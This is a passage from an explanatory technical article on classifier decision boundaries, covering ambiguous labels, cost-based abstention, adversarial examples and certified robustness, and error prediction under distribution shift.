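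The scores would probably work less well on an ordinary network, because Weiss and colleagues included 20,000 AmbiGuess images in the training data. A network trained with these images ranked the intended pair of classes as the two most probable for 95 per cent of ambiguous digits, compared with 32 per cent for a network trained without them. Only the team judged the images. They reviewed 300 from each dataset and found few bad digits, but many clothing images were unrealistic overlays, such as a shoe on a bag.

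### Accepting any defensible label

The simplest way to score an ambiguous case is to count any defensible answer as correct. On the AmbiGuess digits, networks trained with similar images matched a single assigned label only 53 per cent of the time. But their top two classes were usually the intended pair, so their answer was one of the two defensible digits at least 95 per cent of the time. Scoring against one label would mark 47 per cent of the answers wrong, even though most of those were defensible.

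The tester has to decide how many people must choose a label before it counts as defensible. If only one person out of 51 disagrees, that person may have clicked the wrong button, but ten people who disagree probably had a reason. This method also ignores how harmful each error would be. If a third of people see a pedestrian in a blurry picture and the rest see a signpost, both labels are defensible, but a car that acts on "signpost" takes a much greater risk. When a written policy defines the classes, as with disputed requests to language models, the policy's writers can instead settle a type of case by adding a rule.

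### Comparing probabilities with the spread of human labels

Peterson and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with people's answers using cross-entropy,

−Σ hᵢ ln mᵢ,

where hᵢ is the share of people who chose class i and mᵢ is the model's probability for it. Suppose 70 per cent of people see a cat and 30 per cent a dog. A model that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.61, which is the best possible score for this picture. One that gives 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.39, although both models answer "cat" and would count as equally accurate.

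The best possible score is zero when everyone agrees and rises as people disagree more, so a high average score may only mean that the pictures are ambiguous. Subtracting the best possible score from each result leaves 0 for the first model and 0.78 for the second. The method needs many judgements per input, and it assumes that the model should match the people who gave them. For a medical scan, disagreement among radiologists matters more than disagreement among paid volunteers.

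### Abstaining

A system may also be able to abstain and pass the case to a person. Chow published a rule for this in 1970, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of classes. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If p is the true probability of the most likely class, answering with that class costs 1 − p on average, and answering with any other class costs at least as much. Abstaining is therefore the cheaper choice when

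1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c.

If abstaining costs c = 0.2 and a wrong answer costs 1, the model should abstain when its confidence is below 0.8, provided its confidence is accurate. Answering costs 0.3 on average at a confidence of 0.7, 0.2 at 0.8, and 0.1 at 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost for two classes. The model answers "positive" whenever the probability of that class is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

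Unequal penalties for errors can widen this range greatly. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, and still 0.2 for abstaining, staying silent has the lowest expected penalty only when the probability of danger is below 0.2/99, or about 0.2 per cent. Raising the alarm has the lowest only when the probability is above 80 per cent. The system should send everything in between to a person, which is practical only if few cases fall there.

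A tester can use the same penalties, 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, to score a model. Suppose a test has 80 clear images and 20 on which people split 60 to 40, and two models each answer all the clear images and get 76 right. The first model also answers the ambiguous images, always picking the majority's class. If each image's label comes from one randomly chosen person, this model makes 4 + 8 = 12 errors on average, for a total penalty of 12. The second model abstains on all 20 ambiguous images, for a total penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. A model that abstains on every image gets a penalty of 20, so this scoring method does not reward excessive caution.

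The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. If a model gives answers with confidence 0.85 but only 70 per cent of them are correct, their average cost is 0.3 and the model should have abstained. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the best rule for a given model in terms of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Under that rule, a model should also abstain on a clear picture that it misclassifies with high confidence, but its confidence would lead it to answer.

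## Are adversarial examples near-boundary cases?

An attacker can make a classifier read a clear 5 as a 6 by changing the pixels so little that people still see a 5. Even if the classifier labeled the original image with very high confidence, that image is a near-boundary case, because a small change flips the label. The altered image may lie just past the boundary or deep in the wrong region, where the classifier's confidence is high again.

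### How an image can be close to the boundary at high confidence

A photograph from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a two-class linear classifier takes these numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each one a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255, about 0.03, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

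A change of this size is hard to see, but it lowers the score from 4.8 (99.2 per cent confidence) to −4.8, where the classifier is just as confident in the wrong class. Half the change is enough to reach the boundary. If each number instead moves up or down at random by 8/255, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.17. The image is therefore confidently classified and stable under random noise, but close to the boundary in one particular direction.

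Deep networks behave similarly. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) treated each image as a vector and measured the length of the change that flipped the network's answer. For two networks trained on ImageNet, the change averaged 0.19 and 0.27 per cent of the image vector's length.

### DeepFool: an upper bound on the distance

DeepFool is an attack that tries to find the shortest change that flips the answer. With two classes, it computes the score f and its slope ∇f at the current point and treats the classifier as linear with that slope. It then moves to the nearest point where the linear version has a score of zero, using the distance formula for linear classifiers. The step is

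−f × ∇f / ‖∇f‖².

The real classifier is curved, so the new point is usually not exactly on the boundary. DeepFool recomputes the score and slope there, takes another step, and repeats this until the classifier's answer changes. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool finally lengthens the total change by 2 per cent.

For example, let f = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, so the boundary is an ellipse. At the starting point (4, 1), the score is 16 and the gradient is (8, 8), so the first step is (−1, −1), which leads to (3, 0). There the score is 5 and the gradient is (6, 0), so the next point is (2.17, 0). The one after that is (2.006, 0), and later points approach (2, 0). The total change is therefore (−2, −1). Lengthening it by 2% gives the point (1.96, −0.02), where the score is slightly negative and the classification has flipped.

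That point is 2.28 from the start, but the nearest point on the ellipse, about (1.96, 0.19), is only 2.19 away. DeepFool follows the slope at each step and never checks for a shorter route. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it may not find the smallest change, so its result is only an upper bound on the distance.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class and steps towards the nearest. It chooses again at every step, so the target class can change.

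*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) examined how far DeepFool's changes are from the shortest ones. The shortest change has to end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. In the ellipse example, DeepFool's change is about 27 degrees off the perpendicular at (2, 0). On a CIFAR-10 network, the paper found that DeepFool's changes were often not perpendicular to the boundary, and that they could be shortened by roughly a tenth before the share that still fooled the network dropped sharply.

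SuperDeepFool takes DeepFool steps until the classifier's answer flips, keeps only the part of the total change that is perpendicular to the boundary there, and starts again from the resulting point. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the median length of the change from DeepFool's 0.15 to 0.10, but needed 32 slope calculations instead of 14. SuperDeepFool also gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so DeepFool's median was at least one and a half times the true median distance.

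### Proofs that no small change flips the answer

A failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A tester needs a proof to show that the boundary is at least a certain distance away. Exact verification methods determine whether any change up to a given length alters the classifier's answer. Conservative methods either prove that no such change exists or give no answer, which can happen even when the image is safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that nobody had scaled exact methods beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Even at that size, the methods worked only on networks whose training had limited what they could learn.

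Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Developers start with any classifier, make many copies of the input, add normally distributed random noise to each copy and return the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. If the original classifier gives the most common answer for a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up for a share p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

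R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.25, shares of 90 and 10 per cent give a radius of 0.32, and shares of 99 and 1 per cent give 0.58.

With two classes, R is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses the worst case for an image that an attacker has shifted by a distance δ. Of all the original classifiers with the same p_A, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and p_A fixes that boundary's distance from the image at σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Until δ reaches that distance, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the original side, so the most common answer stays the same for this classifier and for every other with the same p_A. Cohen and colleagues also prove that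 these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

Testers have to estimate the probabilities by sampling and use a cautious lower limit for p_A. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, testers can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With two classes and σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to 0.62. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably right within that radius for 49 per cent of images, and was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 scored 12 and 44 per cent.

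The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and gives no lower bound on the original classifier's distance to its decision boundary. If the original is linear, the two classifiers are identical and the radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For a deep network they can differ greatly, so a certificate applies to a deployed system only if that system does the smoothing.

### How far training can move the boundary

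Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to increase input distances. In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track how the boundary approached images during ordinary training of small networks on digits and clothing. They also tried adversarial training on the same networks. When they replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples, the average distance shrank much less than in ordinary training, and on digits one of their two distance measures rose steadily. The exact size of these trends is uncertain because DeepFool's errors may have changed during training.

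Mickisch and colleagues also found that, with both kinds of training, the images a network misclassified were closer to the boundary on average than those it classified correctly. They suggest that this is because training penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. The network's confidence was usually high for both groups, so input distance may help testers find some errors that confidence misses, although measuring it requires an attack on every image.

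RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers designed to resist attack. Its main measure, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly even when an attacker may alter them. In its best-known category, the attacker may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows four networks, and its last column gives the share of correctly classified images that each network can be made to misclassify by such a change, calculated from the other two columns.

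| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that an attacker can flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | All |
| Highest on RobustBench (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | At least 21% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% | At least 22% |
| Small network with a proof | 44.73% | 32.24% to 32.64% | 27% to 28% |

With ordinary training, every correctly classified test image was within 8/255 of an error. In the best adversarially trained networks, the boundary is farther away than that for almost four-fifths of the images they classify correctly. For the small network in the last row, a proof gives a lower bound and an attack gives an upper bound, and the two are less than half a percentage point apart. But its accuracy on unaltered images is less than half that of the others.

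The figures for the second and third networks are upper bounds, because a stronger attack may find more errors. One network on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, but a further attack lowered it to 73.10 per cent. The figure in the third row could fall in the same way, because its source, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, uses AutoAttack alone. In April 2026, the leaderboard listed no networks from 2025 or 2026, so its top score may be lower than the best in the field.

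Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66 per cent, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average of 46.69 per cent for 30 ImageNet networks, but against changes half as large, up to 4/255.

Bunzel also found that 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. The loss can be smaller. Wu and colleagues' network is more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one in the table, though still well below the 99.5 per cent that the best ordinary classifier achieves. Moving the boundary away from typical images may therefore make the system worse for a developer who cares mainly about everyday errors.

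### Where the altered image ends up

When an attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, a further small change to the image can restore the correct answer. A defence called region classification exploits this by classifying 100 slightly altered copies of an image and returning the most common answer, much as randomised smoothing does.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, designed the OptMargin attack to get around this defence. It searches for one small change that fools the classifier on the image and on 19 copies shifted in different directions. The resulting image usually stays misclassified after a small random change. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on samples of 100 test images.

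| Images | Digits, one answer | Digits, region classification | Photographs, one answer | Photographs, region classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

Region classification corrected most of the errors from the attack that stopped at the boundary but almost none of those from OptMargin. For photographs, OptMargin's changes were only 37 per cent larger on average than the other attack's. For digits, they were about twice as large, and people could see them but still read the digits easily. An attacker can therefore push an image well past the boundary with little extra distortion, as in the linear example, where doubling an invisible change restored the classifier's confidence.

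He and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in at least about 1,000 directions around each image. Images from the attack that stopped at the boundary were close to it in most directions. OptMargin's images were farther away, though still closer than unaltered images, and most directions led to the same neighbouring class. A detector trained on these patterns distinguished OptMargin's images from unaltered ones with 90.4 per cent accuracy. They warned that a more sophisticated attack might imitate the surroundings of an unaltered image.

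An attacker who knows that testers rely on a score based on near-ties, such as DeepGini, can therefore evade it easily. To find the weakness itself, testers have to measure how close the original images are to the boundary.

### What errors under noise reveal about distance

Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, but the few noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong contain information about the distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ in each input value causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

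d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1 per cent and σ = 0.1, this gives a distance of 0.1 × 2.326, or about 0.233. The number of input values does not affect this distance, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that part always has a standard deviation of 0.1. The length of the whole noise vector does grow with the number of values. With 3,072 values, it is typically 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A 1 per cent error rate under noise of length 5.5 therefore implies an error only 0.233 away, about 1/24 of that length.

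This is the two-class smoothing formula with μ = 1 − p_A. In smoothing, it gives a guaranteed minimum distance from an input to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary. Ford and colleagues use it to predict the distance to the original classifier's boundary, and the prediction is exact only if that boundary is flat.

They tested the prediction on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1 per cent error rate, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those expected for a flat boundary. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose boundary was farther from the images than the noise errors implied.

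For an individual image, the error rate for one wrong class under noise can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind. Ford and colleagues describe a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. At that error rate, a flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error 0.246 away, and their attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found a different error only 0.024 away.

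### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality adds

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Take a clean image, add noise with standard deviation σ, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

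−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 produces an error rate of μ = 0.01, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.233 of an error, whatever the classifier. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance to an error at that error rate.

The inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, but not how far the clean image can be. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all noise vectors with σ = 0.1 have lengths close to 5.54, and about 1 per cent are longer than 5.71. The error rate on noisy copies is therefore about 1 per cent, and a typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality allows. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, far more than the 0.233 that a flat boundary would imply at that error rate. The evidence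 that clean images are close to errors comes from attacks on real networks, not from the inequality.

For noisy images, the inequality implies that robustness requires a very low error rate. For typical noisy copies with σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 from any error, the error rate under that noise must be below about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues found that five networks already came close to the largest median distance their error rates allowed. To increase that distance much further, developers would have to lower the error rate under noise, since reshaping the boundary at the same error rate could gain little.

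### Why is the boundary so close?

One explanation for adversarial examples is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the classifier's score, and a classifier that rarely errs under noise can still have an error very close to the input. Ford and colleagues' measurements support this relation between distance and error rate. But the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on RobustBench classify images of the same size, yet their robust accuracies are 0 and over 73 per cent respectively. Some theorems set limits for every possible classifier, but Ford and colleagues note that they typically concern simple artificial distributions, because proving them requires an exact description of the data.

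Another explanation is that networks use features that predict the class well but are easy to alter. In a simplified example, each of 3,072 input values averages 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses one value is right 52 per cent of the time, while one that uses the sum of all the values is right 99.7 per cent of the time. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.1 towards the other class, the second classifier's accuracy falls to 0.3 per cent. The pattern it learned is real, and ignoring these values would make it less accurate on unaltered inputs. The accuracy loss that Bunzel measured is consistent with this explanation, although adversarial training could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

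In the tilted-boundary explanation, which Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016, the boundary tilts in a direction in which the training data hardly vary. Suppose the two classes are at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always zero in the training data. The boundaries x₁ = 0 and x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 give the same answers on all these data. The point (1, 0) is 1 away from the upright boundary but about 0.1 away from the tilted one. With the tilted boundary, an attacker can therefore flip the answer by changing x₂ slightly, although x₂ has nothing to do with the class.

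Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in 2019 that helps separate the fragile-feature explanation from the tilted-boundary one. They altered training images slightly until a network assigned them to a wrong class, then trained a new network on the altered images with that class as the label, even though the labels look wrong to a person. The new network should do better than chance on ordinary images only if the alterations contain features that really predict the class, rather than just exploiting a meaningless tilt. It did far better than chance on unaltered test images. This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes use predictive features, but other changes may still exploit a tilt.

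The cause of an adversarial example affects what a tester should conclude from it. A tilted decision boundary may matter little without an attacker, since valid inputs rarely vary in the direction an attack would use. A classifier that relies on a fragile feature can also fail without an attacker, when a different camera or image format removes that feature.

### When the correct class changes and the answer does not

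A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when a small change has altered the correct class. Suppose someone turns a handwritten 4 into a 9 by changing five pixels at the top from white to black. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the straight-line distance between the two images is √5, or about 2.2. Changing each of the image's 784 pixels by 0.08 moves it the same distance but leaves a readable 4, so distance alone does not show whether the correct class has changed.

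A classifier that keeps its answer for every change up to a length of 2.5 must get either the 4 or the 9 wrong, so a certificate with that radius would guarantee an error. The smoothing formula contains no information about the correct class, so someone has to check that the correct class stays the same throughout the certified region. Limits on individual pixels need the same check. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5, any digit can become a uniform grey square, and no classifier should keep its answer for all such changes.

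In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could alter the class-specific content of images without changing a network's response. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to digits that altered the class people saw, while classifiers with proven robustness kept their original answers. They argued that training a classifier to resist small changes can make this failure worse, because the classifier may learn to ignore changes that matter.

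A classifier can also make an error by keeping its answer when a change to an image changes the correct class. A search for flipped answers can't find these errors. The altered image may be far from the model's boundary, particularly if developers have trained the classifier to keep the boundary far from the training images. Contrast sets can expose these errors because their edits change the correct class.

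## Does nearness to the boundary predict failure when the data change?

The inputs a classifier receives can change without any attacker. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or winter may come to a city where developers collected all their driving data in summer. If such a distribution shift moves every input slightly towards the boundary, the inputs nearest to it fail first. But a shift can also bring inputs unlike any in the training data, which the classifier may get wrong with high confidence, or the correct boundary may move while the inputs look the same. Nearness to the model's boundary predicts these last two kinds of failure much less well.

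### Shifts that carry inputs across the boundary

An input's signed margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is wrong when this margin is negative, so the error rate is the share of margins below zero. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The error rate is then 2.3 per cent. It rises to 6.7 per cent if a shift in the data lowers every margin by 0.5, and to 15.9 per cent if the shift lowers every margin by 1.

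In this example, every new error comes from an input whose margin was smaller than the shift. A tester who knew that all margins would fall by 1 could list the failures in advance.

Real shifts rarely affect all inputs equally. Suppose instead that the fall in margin varies at random between inputs, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The error rate is then 14.4 per cent, and about 45 per cent of the errors are on inputs whose margins were above 1 before the shift. Small margins still indicate a higher risk. After the shift, the classifier mislabels half of the inputs whose margins started below 1, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

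In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) analyse how this happens in a linear classifier. A few signal features determine the correct class, and the rest are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so the correct class stays the same. The classifier is vulnerable if it gives weight to nuisance features and the shift tends to move them in the direction opposite to those weights.

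Suppose the classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.1 on average. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 1. Positive answers with a score below 1 will therefore tend to become negative.

The paper's theorem gives a lower limit on how often they flip. Let k be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ the average shift against those weights, and σ a measure of how much the shift in each feature varies. If the features shift independently and no positive score exceeds C, which must be at most kτγ, each positive answer flips with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

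Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

In the example, kτγ is 1. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.5, Γ is about 3.1, and at least 95 per cent of the positive answers flip.

When only some inputs have scores below the cut-off kτγ, as is usual, their share should be close to the error rate after the shift. Sanyal and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 300 features, only one of which was a signal feature. At every training-set size they tried, the share of positive answers with scores below the cut-off was very close to the actual error rate after the shift. This is good evidence that small margins can predict failure when the shift acts in this way. But to compute the cut-off, a tester has to know the size and direction of the shift, which is rarely possible before it happens.

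The simulation also shows why a classifier might rely on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues gave 20 per cent of the training examples the wrong label. The signal feature can't account for a wrong label, so a classifier that fits such examples has to use nuisance features. With more training data there were more wrong labels to fit, and accuracy after the shift fell even though accuracy on ordinary data rose.

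### Confident answers far from the training data

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the origin in almost any direction.

The proof relies on the fact that each ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. For an input x, the point αx moves outwards in a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, every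 score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit.

For example, suppose the scores of two classes in the outermost region are 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 4. The first class then leads by 0.5α − 3. At α = 10 the lead is 2 and the confidence is 88 per cent, and at α = 20 the lead is 7 and the confidence is 99.9 per cent. The result requires only that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes, and identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network.

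Common remedies do not prevent this. If developers divide all the scores by ten to improve calibration, the confidence at α = 20 falls to 67 per cent, but it exceeds 99 per cent again at α = 110. A system that abstains when its confidence is low will still answer these inputs, because its confidence is high. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so a network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 10 per cent.

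The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so α can't grow without limit. Networks can still be very confident about images unlike their training data. To reduce this confidence, Hein and colleagues propose adding noise images to the training data, searching near each one for the point where the network is most confident, and penalising the confidence there. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

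A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar combination of familiar features. Coloured MNIST is a version of the handwritten digits in which the label is whether the digit is below 5, and colour usually goes with the label. Suppose, hypothetically, that low digits are usually red and high ones green, and that a classifier computes

score = 2 × shape + 6 × colour,

where shape is 1 for a low digit and −1 for a high one, and colour is 1 for red and −1 for green. A red 3 scores 8. A green 3 scores 2 − 6 = −4, so the classifier calls it a high digit with 98 per cent confidence.

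If colour matches the label in 95 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the images in use, the classifier's error rate rises from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. The shift changes how common each combination of colour and label is, but no image has a score within 4 of zero before or after it, so a list of images with small margins would be empty.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this kind of cue by training more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the object in the picture. Among models that fitted all their training labels, including many wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on ordinary test images tended to have lower accuracy on shifted ones. When the training labels were correct, the two accuracies rose together, so the misleading cue alone was not enough to reverse the relation.

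### Are unfamiliar inputs near the boundary?

Experiments with real photographs seem at first to contradict Hein and colleagues. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) found that the features of images from other datasets tended to be closer to the boundaries than those of familiar images.

Their detector, fDBD, uses this difference to flag unfamiliar inputs. It computes the feature distance from an input to the boundary with each rival class, using the earlier formula for a network's last layer. It then averages these distances and divides the result by the distance between the input's features and the average of the training features. A low result suggests the input is unfamiliar. The calculation adds almost no time to classification.

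Liu and Qin measured how many unfamiliar images a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, fDBD let through 31 per cent on average, compared with 61 per cent for a detector based on confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, the figures were 51 and 67 per cent. Boundary distance in the features is therefore a better sign than confidence that an image is unfamiliar, but about half of the unfamiliar images still passed in the ImageNet test. Combining fDBD with a method that adjusts the network's activations reduced the ImageNet figure to 21 per cent.

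The division in the formula helps reconcile the two findings. Liu and Qin found that the average distance to the boundaries grows as features move away from the training average, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image whose features are far from the training average can therefore be as far from the boundaries as a familiar image whose features are closer to it. They also proved, for a simplified model in which the features of each class form a round cluster, that familiar features tend to be farther from the boundary than unfamiliar ones at the same distance from the average.

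For example, suppose a classifier uses two features, the training average is (0, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line where the first feature is zero.

| Input | Features | Distance to boundary | Distance to average | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 3) | 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Unfamiliar, ten times as far out | (10, 30) | 10 | 31.6 | 0.32 |

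The input at (1, 3) is like most of the unfamiliar photographs that Liu and Qin tested, which are closer to the boundary than familiar ones. The input at (10, 30) is like those in the theorem by Hein and colleagues. It is farther from the boundary than the familiar input, and the classifier is more confident about it, but its ratio is still low. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Liu and Qin tested real photographs, which have a limited range of pixel values, while the theorem concerns inputs that move outwards without limit.

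Some unfamiliar inputs do not have an unusual ratio. An input at (40, 0) has a ratio of 1, the same as the familiar input, although it is ten times as far out. When the distance from the average was used alone to separate the two groups of photographs in the ImageNet tests, it did little better than chance on two sets of unfamiliar images and worse than chance on the other two.

These results also give only limited support for searching near the boundary. The detector averages over the boundaries with all rival classes, and it did better as Liu and Qin included more of them. The distance to the nearest boundary, which determines whether an input is a near-boundary case, was less informative. The test images showed things outside the network's classes, so the network could not have classified them correctly. A green 3, by contrast, belongs to one of the classes, and a classifier that has learned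 to rely on colour may compute quite ordinary features for it.

### When the correct boundary moves

If the airport in the earlier example lowers its bag limit from 23 to 20 kilograms, and 8 per cent of bags weigh between the two, a model that was always right under the old limit will now be wrong about those bags. The pictures, the scores and every distance to the model's boundary stay the same, so no measure computed from the model alone can reveal the change.

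Unlabelled data from the new setting may not help either. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, such data determine its accuracy only if they also determine the probability of each label for each input. Those probabilities would be enough to build the best possible classifier.

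They show that the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different error rates. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90 per cent of ill patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, and a classifier labels patients ill whenever they test positive. In the hospital where developers built the classifier, half of the patients are ill, 60 per cent test positive and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In a new hospital, 78 per cent test positive.

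One possible reason, called label shift, is that more patients are ill there, while the test works as before. Then 80 per cent must be ill, and the error rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per cent. Another, called covariate shift, is that positive results are more common but a given result means the same as before. In the first hospital, 25 per cent of patients with a positive result were healthy, and 12.5 per cent of those with a negative result were ill. The error rate in the new hospital is then 0.78 × 25 + 0.22 × 12.5, or about 22 per cent. The new hospital's test results are identical in the two cases, so to know which error rate applies, someone has to find out who is ill or have a good reason to assume one kind of shift.

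With a suitable assumption, unlabelled data can sometimes be enough to show which feature a classifier should use. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, consider a learner that knows one of two features predicts the label in both the old and the new data, but not which one. With coloured digits, the features could be shape and colour, and both might fit the training labels perfectly. If the new digits have familiar shapes but colours that never occurred in training, the unlabelled images show that colour is the wrong feature. If they have the same shapes and colours in new combinations, the learner needs labels to tell which feature is right, but a few may be enough because each one can show this.

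Whatever the cause of the shift, a tester can estimate the error rate from labels for a random sample of new inputs. With 200 labels, a tester can estimate an error rate of 16 per cent to within about 5 percentage points, provided that the labellers apply the new rule and not the old one.

### Forecasting the error rate from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) for forecasting the error rate when labels are too slow or expensive to obtain. The tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary validation inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the forecast error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 validation inputs wrong, and 80 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62, and if 150 of 1,000 new inputs are below it, the forecast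 error rate is 15 per cent. The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the two numbers match.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets under several kinds of change, including blurred or noisy pictures, newly collected versions of old test sets and new subtypes of known classes. They report that its forecasts were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

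The normal-margin example shows where the method can go wrong. Suppose there are two classes, so that confidence depends only on the size of the margin, not its sign. The inputs below the threshold are those with a margin between −0.21 and 0.21, which make up 2.3 per cent of the original data.

| Fall in every margin | Actual error rate | ATC forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
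| 1 | 15.9% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 16.3% |

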